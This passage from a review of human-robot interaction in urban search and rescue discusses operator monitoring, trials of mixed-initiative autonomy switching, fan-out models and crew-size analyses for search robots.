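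The crews' own reports fit the model better. As the automation did more, crews rated their cooperation with it lower and reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. But the ratings don't show whether operators noticed they were losing track before it affected their performance, or simply disliked a system that took over their work.

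Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Part of the disagreement is about what experiments can predict. In an earlier article, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simple tasks. They preferred to study complex work directly and draw design principles from it. Wickens and colleagues still regard the laboratory pattern as the best available guide, but agree that its application to complex work is an open question.

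Another nuclear experiment fits the trade-off better. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures let operators perform well with less mental workload but reduced their situation awareness. The nuclear results therefore conflict with each other and with the laboratory pattern.

The objection about the valve matters most for search robots. If a slab shifts in front of a robot whose software is working, the operator is in much the same position as the nuclear crews. The crews' results give some reason to hope that a trained operator would cope as well with more automation as with less. If the software overlooks a victim's dusty hand, the automation itself has failed, and the later nuclear experiment did not test that kind of failure.

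Most experiments also stage several failures in one session. People tend to miss the first failure of an automated system more often than later ones, because they watch more closely after the first. An operator whose software has overlooked a survivor may never learn of the error, and so would trust the software just as much when searching the next void.

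## Experiments with one operator and one search robot

Most experiments on monitoring used simulated aircraft or industrial plants, and did not require participants to search for a person through a camera near the floor. Other trials paired one operator, or one small team, with one search robot. The early trials fixed who would drive for the whole run, while later ones let the operator, the robot or both change the level of autonomy during the run.

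### Letting the robot drive

The Idaho laboratory tested two of its robot's modes with 107 visitors to its annual science exposition, as Bruemmer, Few and colleagues (2005) report in *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control*. Visitors steered the robot themselves in safe mode. In shared mode the robot drove, but let them steer briefly when they moved the joystick. They were 3 to 78 years old, with a mean age of 14, and none had controlled a robot remotely before. Without practice, each had 60 seconds to find five objects, including two mannequins and a stuffed dog, among office dividers and pylons.

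Visitors found significantly more objects when the robot drove (an average of 2.87) than when they drove (2.35). *I call shotgun!* (Bruemmer, Boring and colleagues, 2004) reports the same comparison and concludes that people did best when they concentrated on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions.

This fits the idea that steering takes attention away from looking. But the visitors were using the joystick for the first time, so they may simply have driven badly. A trained operator might gain much less from handing over the steering.

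In a later Idaho experiment, twenty teams of six, mostly high school students, had to get three mannequins into the camera's view in a maze at the St. Louis Science Center. Two people drove, two worked the camera and two followed the robot on a map. Teams took an average of 467 seconds in shared mode and 641 in safe mode. They also moved the joystick less in shared mode, which the researchers used as a sign of lower workload. This is some evidence that the robot's driving helps even when no single person is overloaded.

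The researchers counted an error each time someone pushed the joystick in a direction that the robot had blocked. Teams made 16.8 errors in shared mode and 25.1 in safe mode, but the safe mode runs were longer. The error rate was about 2.2 per minute in shared mode and 2.3 in safe mode, so shared mode reduced errors mostly by shortening the run.

The people following the map also had a printed copy showing where the mannequins were. The experiment therefore measured how quickly a team could reach known places, and provides little evidence of whether the team would notice someone it didn't expect.

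Between these two experiments, the researchers tested whether drivers need video. Sixty-four visitors to the science centre each spent three minutes exploring the maze in safe mode to build as large a map as possible. Half saw live video, and the other half saw a 3D view that the software drew from the robot's map. Both groups mapped about the same area, but those with the 3D view made fewer errors (11.0 against 14.3) and moved the joystick less.

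The interface with the 3D view needed only 64,000 bits per second, while the video alone needed 3 million. This difference matters when concrete weakens the radio signal. But the 3D view shows only walls and obstacles, and would not show a victim's hand. When the link is poor, an operator could perhaps steer the robot using the 3D view and turn on the video only in places that need a closer look.

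### Letting the robot look for victims too

The Idaho robot drove itself while people did all the looking. Gabrecht (2016), in *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue*, tested a simulated robot that drove itself and also marked victims, hazard signs and bombs. At the University of Nottingham, 39 staff and students used it to search virtual offices damaged by an explosion. They could take over at any time, though Gabrecht encouraged them to leave the robot in automatic mode. Every 25 seconds, they also had to count blue boxes on a second screen.

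Gabrecht divided the participants into three groups. The first group's robot made no mistakes. The second group's robot performed poorly for one 45-second period, when it failed to look into some corners and missed a target. The third group's robot performed poorly in two periods, missing one target and marking something that was not a target. Every participant did three runs of about five to seven minutes, each with a different level of clutter, and the order of the levels varied.

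| Average result | No bad spells | One bad spell | Two bad spells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found by person and robot together | 97% | 91% | 88% |
| Time under manual control | 12% | 19% | 25% |
| Extra time compared with the robot running alone | 12% | 26% | 28% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 68 | 64 | 72 |

People with the error-free robot found significantly more targets than either of the other groups, whose robots had one or two periods of poor performance. Workload didn't rise steadily as the robot got worse, and the only significant difference in workload was between the groups with one and two such periods. Frustration was highest with the least reliable robot.

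Another 13 people drove manually throughout. Only people using a robot that averaged 97% reliability found significantly more targets and finished faster than this group. Gabrecht wrote that no existing robot was that successful. The result shows that promising automation can fail to outperform manual driving. However, 97% is not a threshold that a rescue team should adopt, because with about 13 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from a less reliable robot.

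The Idaho and Nottingham results are compatible because the two robots did different jobs. Together, the results support automating steering more strongly than automating visual search. The two tasks are hard to separate completely, though, because even an operator who does all the looking can't see what is in a corner if the robot drives past without turning its camera.

Clutter also made the robot seem better than it was, because people overlooked more of its mistakes when there was more to look at. Gabrecht calculated the robot's success rate as each participant would have seen it, counting only the mistakes that participant noticed. The robot appeared to find 77% of targets in the least cluttered offices and 86% in the most cluttered. Yet people and robot together found 93% of targets in the least cluttered offices and only 88% in the most cluttered. Rubble is more cluttered than any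 of these offices, so an operator's impression of a detector at a disaster site is poor evidence of how well it works.

In another experiment, Gabrecht had the robot announce when its reliability was low. The 23 participants watched it more closely during those periods and turned to a second task when it reported high reliability. One version also explained why its reliability was low. Most participants preferred that version, but it did not significantly improve their performance or reduce their workload.

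Such announcements could direct an operator's attention to the right moments if the software can detect the cause, such as poor light or a failing sensor, but not if it simply fails to recognise a hand.

### Letting the operator switch during the run

When the level of autonomy is fixed, either the operator or the robot drives throughout, even when the other would do better. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, tested whether operators could choose well when to drive and when to let the robot drive. Twenty-three people first trained until they could complete a practice course without collisions. They then drove a simulated wheeled robot through an 11 by 13.5 m maze and back, once with a joystick, once by clicking destinations on a map for the robot to drive to, and once with a button that let them switch between these two methods.

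The researchers added noise to the robot's laser readings in one part of the maze and distracted the operator in another. For the distraction, they handed the operator ten cards, each showing two 3D shapes, and asked whether the shapes were identical or mirror images. Operators had to give the cards priority over driving, much as a real operator might have to stop and answer the search team manager.

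| Average result | Joystick only | Robot drives to clicked points | Operator switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 430 s | 484 s | 414 s |
| Collisions | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 48 | 35 | 41 |

Switching was the fastest, but it saved only 16 seconds compared with the joystick. It was more useful for reducing collisions. Most collisions with the joystick happened while people were trying to drive and judge the cards at the same time, and the button allowed them to let the robot drive. Deciding when to switch seems to have taken effort, since people reported less workload when the robot did all the driving. Many still preferred switching and told the researchers it was more fun.

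The maze suited switching because the two kinds of trouble never overlapped, so the person or the robot, or both, could always drive normally. In a collapsed building, dust could block the camera and the laser at the same time, and switching would not help. The operators also had a complete map and nothing to search for, so the experiment tested only driving.

### A controller that can also switch

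An operator who is too busy to drive may also be too busy to press the button. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, therefore built a mixed-initiative controller, which can change the level of autonomy as well. It works like this:

1. The operator gives the robot a destination. Planning software finds a route on the map and works out how fast the robot should be moving along it, *s*<sub>E</sub>. The software ignores obstacles that are not on the map, so this speed is optimistic.
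2. The controller subtracts the robot's actual speed, *s*<sub>R</sub>, to get the current error: *e*<sub>t</sub> = *s*<sub>E</sub> − *s*<sub>R</sub>.
3. It averages this with earlier errors, so that a short pause counts for little: *E*<sub>t</sub> = 0.06 *e*<sub>t</sub> + 0.94 *E*<sub>t−1</sub>.
4. It rates the averaged error as small, medium or large. These categories overlap, and "large" begins to outweigh "medium" at about 0.074 m/s.
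5. If the error is large, the controller switches from joystick to autonomous driving or the reverse. It makes an exception when the robot is reversing, because someone may be backing out of a tight spot.
6. It sounds an alarm, announces the new mode and shows it on the screen. It then cannot switch again for a couple of seconds.

Suppose the operator has been driving perfectly and stops to mark a victim on a floor plan. The error jumps to 0.1 m/s, the highest value the controller uses. After ten updates the average error is 0.046 m/s, which is still not large. After 22 updates it passes 0.074 m/s, and the robot starts driving itself.

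Chiou and colleagues chose the 0.06 and the boundary for a large error by replaying the 2016 runs to find the values that best predicted when people had switched. An early version with a single cutoff switched far too often in a pilot test, so they added the overlapping categories and the exception for reversing.

The controller measures only progress towards the destination. It does not detect why progress has stopped or whether the other party is ready to drive. If the robot gets stuck while driving autonomously, the controller gives control to the operator, who may be busy with another task.

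### The simulated and physical trials

Seven months after the 2016 experiment, 16 of its participants returned to the same simulated maze. When both they and the controller could switch the robot's level of autonomy, they took an average of 374 seconds, compared with 419 in their earlier runs with the button. Reported workload fell from 44 to 33, and they judged the cards faster. One participant said that a neglected robot would at least "do something meaningful".

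The researchers warned that practice might explain some of this, and practice could explain most of it, since everyone had driven the maze several times before. On average, the controller made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in a run, and for four people it made none. It may still have helped by letting people stop worrying about the robot, but a comparison with runs from months earlier cannot establish that.

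In another condition, only the controller could switch. People took 392 seconds and reported the lowest workload, 29. The controller switched about three times per run, so the operators' much more frequent switching was probably often unnecessary. Practice could have helped here too, but the controller was at least able to manage the changes in this maze by itself.

The second trial used a real robot in a corridor and offices at the University of Birmingham. Twelve people searched for hazard signs and stuffed animals. Meerkats represented living victims and teddy bears dead ones. After each room, participants had to mark their finds on a floor plan and sketch the robot's route. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

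| Average result | Joystick only | Operator switches | Operator or controller switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 366 s | 328 s | 350 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 39 | 26 | 30 |
| Errors on the floor plan | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Switches | none | 9 | 15 |

Operators who did their own switching were significantly faster than those using only the joystick. Adding the controller brought no further benefit, and times with it did not differ significantly from those in either of the other conditions. The differences in floor plan errors could easily be due to chance. This trial is better evidence than the simulated one because the participants did every condition in the same period and in a varied order. It gives rescue teams good reason to let the operator switch, but little reason yet to let the robot do so as well.

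### The struggle for control

Chiou and colleagues blamed the disappointing result mainly on what they call conflict for control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it or see it in better light. Others struggled to get past the box in the doorway. In both cases the robot stopped making progress towards its destination, so the controller switched to autonomous driving. The operators had not finished, so they switched back, and this could happen repeatedly.

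The number of switches supports this explanation. There were 15 switches per run with the controller, compared with 9 without it. Runs in which the controller switched more often also tended to take longer, though this could be because it intervened more for people who were already slow. Participants generally trusted the controller but sometimes felt that it was intrusive and stopped them driving freely. Some thought it was redundant because they could easily press the button themselves.

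This is a serious fault in a search. An operator who sees a pale shape beside a wall should stop, move closer and look from another angle. Because the controller measures only progress, it would rate this as poor driving and might send the robot on to its original destination.

The Idaho researchers had a similar problem years earlier. When their robot was stuck, it would start manoeuvring by itself, which confused some operators and led them to compete with it for control. The researchers changed the software so that the robot asked permission first, which lowered its autonomy from level 7 to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

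Asking the operator for permission prevents the conflict but gives up much of the benefit Chiou and colleagues wanted, because an operator too busy to drive may not answer. The controller needs some way to tell whether the operator has stopped to look or has turned away.

### Controllers that take account of the operator

In *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2020) used software and an ordinary webcam on top of the operator's screen to estimate how far the operator's head was turned to the side. If the operator was not facing the screen, the robot stayed in autonomous driving or switched to it.

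Eight people used this controller and the earlier one in a simulated search, counting cardboard boxes at marked places while also judging 3D shapes on another computer. With the webcam version, they made slightly fewer switches (5.5 against 6.4), had a lower workload (30 against 35) and gave more correct answers about the shapes (8.5 against 7.6). None of these differences was statistically significant, and the time taken was almost the same. With so few people, the trial mainly shows that the equipment works.

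When the laser became noisy while people were judging shapes, the earlier controller gave them control of the robot. The webcam version removed this annoyance by letting the robot keep driving autonomously. That suits a simulated floor, but it means a robot with bad sensor readings keeps driving with nobody watching. Near a cracked column, the robot should probably stop instead, but neither controller had that option.

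Head direction is also a rough guide to attention. The webcam can detect when an operator turns to talk to the structural specialist. But an operator whose mind has wandered after an hour of looking at concrete may still be facing the screen, and would be classed as available.

*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) adds an estimate of where the operator is trying to go. The software assigns a probability to each of a set of possible destinations, based on the length of the route to it and whether the robot is pointing towards it. If the operator seems to be exploring a place of interest, the controller lets them keep driving.

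The rules form a hierarchy, in which a higher one overrides those below it:

- If the operator is not facing the screen, the robot should drive itself.
- If the operator is steering and seems to be exploring, nothing changes.
- Otherwise, the controller follows the earlier rules about progress and reversing.

Thirteen people tried this controller and the original in a simulated disaster site, where they had to inspect five points in two areas and also judge 3D shapes.

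| Average per run | Original controller | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Switches in total | 28 | 16 |
| Time | 283 s | 272 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 44 | 40 |

Conflicts, collisions and switches all fell significantly, while time and workload did not. The experimenters and participants roughly agreed on the number of conflicts, which makes the fall in conflicts more convincing. Ten people had no collisions with the hierarchy, compared with five using the original. Participants said that conflicts over control had caused many of the collisions, since control could switch while the robot was in the middle of a narrow gap.

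Conflict remained common, however, at about one a minute. Panagopoulos and colleagues compared the hierarchy only with its predecessor, the controller that had caused the problem. They did not include a condition in which only the operator could switch, which had given the best times in the Birmingham offices. The hierarchy is a clear improvement on its predecessor, but this experiment cannot show whether it is better than leaving the switching to the operator.

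Estimating the operator's goal would also be harder in rubble. The software needs a list of places the operator might want to visit, but the place that deserves a closer look may be a gap that nobody knew about until it appeared on the screen.

### When novices and experts step in

These experiments trained all participants to a similar standard, but *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and 5 experienced operators. Each participant watched recordings of a tracked robot exploring four simulated tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. This ended the run, and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done next.

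Each tunnel had a planned failure, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow passage or at a dead end. Novices tended to intervene well before the failure, often because the robot had paused or come close to a wall. The other groups waited longer. Some participants in these groups explained that the robot often recovered on its own, and one gave it 10 to 20 seconds to do so.

Waiting seems to have helped. After the experienced and intermediate groups intervened, the robot covered significantly more ground than it would have alone. Novices' interventions made no significant difference overall, and some made things worse. Experienced operators also chose better points, directing the robot away from the trouble, while novices sometimes sent it into the narrow passage.

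Novices were nevertheless about as confident in their interventions as experienced operators, with average self-ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10. The intermediate group, whose interventions helped, rated their confidence at only 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered this question, but search team managers still should not choose operators based on how ready they feel.

In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with any group's help. Its planned failure came late, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Few people noticed because the robot kept moving, so most interventions in that tunnel were unnecessary. In a rubble search, an operator could likewise intervene when a robot has only paused, but fail to notice when it is moving smoothly through the wrong rooms.

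Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help rather than having to notice for themselves that it needed help. Jiang and colleagues report that this preference was strongest among novices, but they found no significant effect of expertise, so the difference between groups may be due to chance. They suggest that robots should prompt novices more and interrupt experts less. That would help when the robot is stuck, but not when it has chosen the wrong tunnel without detecting a problem.

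The timing results are also less certain than they look. The study had only five experienced operators, and its analysis appears to treat the 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four. Participants could intervene only once per tunnel, which may have encouraged them to save that intervention, whereas a real operator can step in early and again later.

### How far the trials resemble a search

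Most of these runs lasted between one and eight minutes, and even the slower Idaho teams averaged less than eleven. In Mackworth's experiments, most of the fall in detections came within the first half-hour, which is much longer than any of these runs. The trials can therefore measure how people cope with two tasks at once, but not how they perform after an hour of watching. A robot that drives itself may help an operator for the first few minutes but leave the same operator inattentive after fifty, which none of these trials would have detected.

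Targets were also far more common in these experiments than survivors are in collapsed buildings. The Idaho visitors had one minute to find five objects. In the Birmingham offices, every room to be searched held one victim, fully visible from the centre of the room. People miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so these results are a poor guide to searching a building where nearly every room is empty.

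The floors were mostly flat, and most of the robots had wheels. This probably made autonomous driving look better than it would in rubble, where software has to deal with loose debris and slopes that may give way. Jiang and colleagues did use tunnels with steep slopes, but only in simulation.

Most participants were students, university staff or members of the public. Trained rescuers might drive better and be less willing to let a robot take control. *Usage of Autonomy Features in USAR Human-Robot Teams* (Larochelle, Kruijff and van Diggelen, 2013) describes a more realistic arrangement, in which firefighters at a training site used the NIFTi robots from a remote command post while talking to a rescue team in person and by radio. Those conversations are closer to an operator's real distractions than cards with 3D shapes are.

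Most of these experiments measured time, collisions and workload, which are useful for assessing driving but not for finding out whether operators miss victims. This is the largest gap in the research. Gabrecht's experiment is the main exception, because it recorded whether people noticed the robot's mistakes. A controller could reduce collisions and finish sooner while drawing the operator's attention away from the corner where a victim lay, and it would still score well on the usual measures. A more useful trial would leave most rooms empty, half bury a dummy in another, set the software to overlook it, and count how often the operator reports that room clear.

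## Simulations and models of one operator supervising several robots

In the trials with a single robot, operators who let the robot steer had time left to judge cards or look around. They could instead use that time to supervise a second robot, a practice that *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) described as a current trend. One trained person on a rescue team might then search several voids at once. Researchers have mostly studied how many robots one person can handle by using formulas and simulated robots, which cost far less than a fleet of real ones.

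### Deriving fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can keep working effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from how a robot's performance declines once the operator turns to something else. For example, a robot told to drive down a corridor makes good progress until it meets an obstacle and stops. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long an unattended robot works before its performance drops below a threshold that the researcher chooses. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again.

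One cycle of neglect and help lasts *NT + IT*, and the operator is busy for *IT* of it. Each robot therefore takes up this share of the operator's time:

*share = IT / (NT + IT)*

Fan-out is the number of these shares that fit into the whole of the operator's time:

*fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1*

If a robot works for 90 seconds unattended and each intervention takes 30 seconds, fan-out is 90/30 + 1, or four robots. The 1 is the robot that the operator is helping. After helping the first robot, the operator spends 30 seconds on each of the other three and gets back to the first 90 seconds after leaving it.

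If the operator also needs 15 seconds per intervention to work out where the robot is and what has gone wrong, interaction time rises to 45 seconds and fan-out falls to 90/45 + 1, or three robots. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that the time needed to regain this awareness limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. This time also increases as the team grows, because the operator has more situations to keep apart. Scholtz included it in an analysis of semi-autonomous vehicles in desert and woodland, *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, and judged that one operator could control two of them.

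Fan-out can rise without the team covering more ground. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. If the robots in the first example drove at half speed, their neglect time would double to 180 seconds and fan-out would rise from four to seven. But at any moment six robots would be moving at half speed instead of three at full speed, so the team would cover ground at the same rate. The operator would have longer to look into each gap, though.

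### Queues, shared failures and trust

Real robots get stuck at irregular times, so they sometimes have to queue for the operator, unlike the four robots in the example, which need help at perfect intervals. A standard queueing model can estimate the effect if we assume that the robots get stuck independently and that neglect and interaction times are exponentially distributed with the same averages of 90 and 30 seconds. Two or more of the four robots then need the operator at once about 52% of the time. A stuck robot waits 31 seconds on average, and an average of only 2.4 robots are working unattended, instead of 3. The operator is still idle 21% of the time, because there are also random periods when no robot needs help.

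Even that model underestimates the demands on the operator, because robots in the same building do not always fail independently. An aftershock could trap three of them at once, and a dead radio relay could cut off every robot that depends on it.

The formula also treats all requests as equally urgent. A robot on a tilting slab needs help before one stopped on a sound floor, which can wait ten minutes. A robot whose camera shows what may be a hand should probably come before both, but helping it could take far longer than 30 seconds.

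Average workload is therefore a poor guide to the worst moments. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, used measurements from single robots to estimate that ten robots would occupy a shared operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

Researchers later tried to fill the gaps in these models. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, reviewed 35 studies of one person with several robots and traced how the models changed. Models from 2007 and 2008 added the time a robot waits while the operator helps another robot, makes a decision or regains awareness. In 2014, Breslow and colleagues also included how long the operator has to solve a problem before it causes damage, which comes closest to representing the tilting slab.

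Neglect time also depends on the operator. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that people who distrust a robot return to it sooner than they need to. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore split neglect time into how long the robot can manage by itself and how long the operator thinks it can. In their view, the robot's ability sets only an upper limit on fan-out, and the more the operator misjudges this time, the further the team falls below that limit. They tested their model against the two most common older models and found that both older models overestimated fan-out.

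An operator who returns after 45 seconds to a robot that could have worked alone for 90 can serve only 45/30 + 1, or 2.5, robots. An operator who expects the same robot to work alone for 150 seconds leaves it idle for a minute. The novices who stepped in whenever a robot paused would return too early, so a team should not expect a beginner to handle as many robots as the manufacturer's test driver.

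### Wang and Lewis's simulated searches

In most early experiments with several robots, people were asked to drive the robots to places on a map. In *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, Wang and Lewis instead asked people to search for victims. Fourteen people who had never controlled a robot each supervised three wheeled robots in a simulated damaged building with bricks, pipes, mirrors and curtains. Each person did two 20-minute searches in arenas that held 14 victims each.

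In the manual condition, the operator gave each robot a series of waypoints or steered it directly. In the mixed-initiative condition, the robots chose their own routes and coordinated to avoid exploring the same area twice. The operator could redirect any robot, which then resumed exploring by itself. The researchers also ran the robots without an operator, 16 times in each arena. The software could not recognise victims, so in these runs the researchers counted a victim as found if it stayed on camera for at least two seconds and filled at least a ninth of the small video picture.

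| Comparison | Area covered | Victims found |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-initiative and manual | More with mixed-initiative | More with mixed-initiative, but possibly by chance (*p* = 0.088) |
| Mixed-initiative and fully autonomous | No clear difference | More with mixed-initiative |
| Manual and fully autonomous | More with full autonomy | More with manual |

People found a median of 7 victims in one arena and 8 in the other, while the robots alone found a median of 5. This fits the division of labour favoured in the Idaho and Nottingham trials, with the robots driving and the person looking. Wang and Lewis offer the same explanation. In earlier experiments where people only had to navigate, more autonomy had reduced both workload and performance, because the robot took over the whole job and did it less well. In a search, the person can still look for victims while the robots drive.

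The comparison with full autonomy, however, depends heavily on the counting rule. An operator might recognise a victim who fills much less than a ninth of a small picture, or who is in view for one second, and a looser rule would have given the robots a better score. The comparison between the two human conditions does not have this problem. The experiment provides good evidence that cooperating robots help one person cover more ground, but only weak evidence that the person then finds more victims.

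The area participants explored was a poor guide to how many victims they found. Those who explored more than 90% of an arena found anywhere from 7 to all 14 of the victims. A search team manager who saw only a map of the explored area would therefore be unable to tell whether an operator had found everyone or missed half the people in the building.

People who switched between robots more often found more victims. The number of switches accounted for 54% of the variation in victims found in the mixed-initiative condition and 37% in the manual one. This was surprising, because each switch takes time and attention. Wang and Lewis suggest that a moving robot keeps passing places that somebody has to look at briefly, so an operator who stays with one robot misses what the others pass.

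That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not tell participants how often to switch. Those who said they could use the interface well also found more victims, and skilled users may switch faster. This evidence does not yet justify training operators to switch between robots often.

No single figure for fan-out fits every task, because neglect time varies between them. A robot may drive for 90 seconds without help, but if a gap in the rubble stays on the screen for three seconds, the operator can ignore the video for only three seconds without risking a miss. If a proper look takes two seconds, fan-out for watching is 3/2 + 1, or two robots at most, even though the same person could keep four driving. Recording the video removes the time pressure but not the work, since four robots filming for ten minutes each produce forty minutes of video.

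### Larger teams

The Toronto researchers who developed the learning controller also tested it with teams of robots. The controller requests help when it predicts that it will perform poorly alone. Hong and colleagues compared it with full teleoperation in a 3D simulation. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski report that one operator worked with teams of 5, 10, 15 and 20 robots.

Total exploration time increased with the number of robots in both conditions, but significantly more slowly with the learning controller. With that controller, the operator also had less to do and the team performed its task better. In a further comparison, the robots covered more of the scene with the learning controller than with a non-learning method.

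Teleoperation is a weak baseline at these team sizes because a person can steer only one robot at a time. With 20 robots, 19 are standing still, so almost any controller that kept some of them moving should do better. The study shows that learning when to ask for help makes a larger team easier to supervise, but not that one person searches a building better with 20 robots than with five, and the rising exploration times are a reason to doubt that.

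Other studies have looked for the team size at which extra robots stop helping. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood described how to measure this number directly. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance in Olsen and Wood's simulated search levelled off at about eight robots, and that they expected the figure to depend heavily on the task. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski cite one study that found a plateau at six robots and two simulated-search studies that put fan-out at nine. They also note that few researchers have looked for such a threshold.

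*Plan or not* (2014) reports much lower figures from an experiment in which people did a simulated rescue task and solved puzzles at the same time. Fan-out was 2.30 with a robot that could plan and 1.66 with one that couldn't. By the formula, these robots took up about 43% and 60% of the operator's time. The gap between two robots and nine has less to do with people's abilities than with what they had to do for each robot in each experiment.

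*One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, published by Mobility Engineering Technology, describes a study for DARPA, the US military research agency, in which one person supervised 100 ground robots and drones in an urban setting. If each robot in turn needed 30 seconds of the operator's attention, it would have to work alone for almost 50 minutes between interventions. Supervision on that scale is possible only if the operator directs robots in groups or leaves most of them alone, and one person cannot watch 100 video feeds for signs of victims.

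An interface can change how people use a team of robots without reducing their workload. *HORUS* (2025) compared a mixed-reality display for managing several robots with plain teleoperation. People using the display tended to send robots to different areas, while the teleoperators often worked with one robot after another. Overall workload was almost the same, at 2.43 and 2.48 on a five-point scale. Users of the display reported less frustration but more mental demand, possibly because they did less steering and had to keep track of the whole team.

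### Starting from what people need to see

Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke set out a method for finding the ratio of people to robots that best protects the team, bystanders and robots while using people efficiently. The method appears in "The Safe Human-Robot Ratio", a chapter in a book on military robots edited by Barnes and Jentsch (2010). They illustrated it with urban search and rescue, where they had watched real teams work.

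Murphy and Burke's method extends cognitive work analysis, which studies a job by asking what the work requires of people rather than how they currently do it. They focus on viewpoints, or what each team member has to look at, and use these to decide which roles one person can safely combine and which a machine can take over.

When a tracked robot enters a basement, someone has to watch the ground in front of the tracks, someone has to look along the walls and ceiling for victims, and someone outside has to watch the pile for movement. One person might do the first two jobs by stopping the robot to look around. Nobody can do the third from behind a screen, so this search needs at least two people, however well the robot drives and however high the fan-out.

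Peschel (2012), in *Mission Specialist Human-Robot Interaction in Micro Unmanned Aerial Systems*, describes a related model by Murphy and Burke in which people share the robot. The pilot mainly sees the robot from outside, in its surroundings, while the mission specialist mainly sees through its camera. A safety officer needs neither view, and experts outside the team use the data. The model falls between two simpler ones, in which the robot either carries out orders alone or is only a remote tool.

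The clearest case for a larger crew comes from small helicopter drones that inspected buildings after Hurricanes Katrina and Wilma. Murphy, Pratt and Burke (2008) studied 38 flights and concluded in *Crew roles and operational protocols for rotary-wing micro-UAVs in close urban environments* that one drone needed three people. A pilot flew it, a mission specialist directed the inspection and worked the camera, and a flight director watched over everyone's safety and could stop the flight. Murphy and colleagues expected autonomy to reduce the training a pilot needs, but thought that safety might limit how far autonomy could shrink the crew.

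Peschel later tested part of this arrangement with 26 emergency responders, who used a drone to inspect a staged chemical train derailment. Most felt more confident when they controlled the camera themselves from a tablet than when they looked at the pilot's display and asked the pilot to move the camera. Peschel also concluded from observation that the drone still needed a separate pilot, but the study compared ways of dividing the work between two people and did not test one person doing all of it.

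Ground robots can also need extra people because an operator who sees only through the robot's own camera may not be able to tell whether its arm will clear a pipe. In *Best Viewpoints for External Robots or Sensors Assisting Other Robots*, Murphy, Dufek and colleagues report that teams solve this by using a second robot to film the first, so a single task takes two robots and two to four operators. People also tend to choose poor positions for the second robot.

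The researchers aimed to develop a drone, tethered to the ground robot, that finds the best viewpoint by itself and leaves one operator in charge of both. This design still needs the second viewpoint but may not need a second operator to provide it. Good automation can therefore reduce the number of people required if it supplies a view that someone was providing.

### Why the two numbers differ

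Designers can use fan-out to work out how many robots one person can keep busy, while team leaders can use Murphy and Burke's ratio to work out how many people a job needs for everyone to see what they must and nobody to get hurt. Both answers can be right for the same robots. For example, one operator might keep four robots driving while the team still needs a structural specialist to study their images, a person at the entrance to feed out the tethers, and a second person to watch the video.

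They also start from different ideas of what the robot is for. Fan-out rates an interface as better when it needs less of the operator's attention. But when a robot is sent in so that people can look, their attention is the purpose of the mission. *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics*, by CRASAR, the disaster robotics centre with which Murphy works, reports that responders prefer direct remote control for almost every task because they want to see what the robot sees live and change the plan on the spot. A medic who talks to a survivor for an hour through a robot's speaker has a fan-out of one, but that does not mean the system is badly designed.

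Researchers in the two traditions disagree about whether one person can drive and look at the same time. The experiment Murphy cites strongly favours two responders per robot, and two-person crews have been common in real deployments. Wang and Lewis's participants, each supervising three robots alone, found about half the victims. These results are hard to compare because Wang and Lewis's robots did most of the driving. They would be easier to reconcile if an experiment gave single operators and pairs the same self-driving robots and counted the victims each missed. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses a suitable setup, in which eight pairs of operators work together in simulated disasters, but it compares interfaces, not crew sizes.

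It makes sense for a rescue team to settle the viewpoints before using fan-out. If one person must watch the video without interruption, that person's fan-out for driving is irrelevant. If the job consists of keeping robots moving, as when drones photograph a site that engineers will study later, the formula is a reasonable starting point. Fincannon, Jentsch and colleagues (2013) similarly advise in *Best Practices In Human Operation Of Robotic/Unmanned Vehicles* that added vehicles should bring a new capability or reliable autonomy to the team.

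### Rubble, radio and consequences

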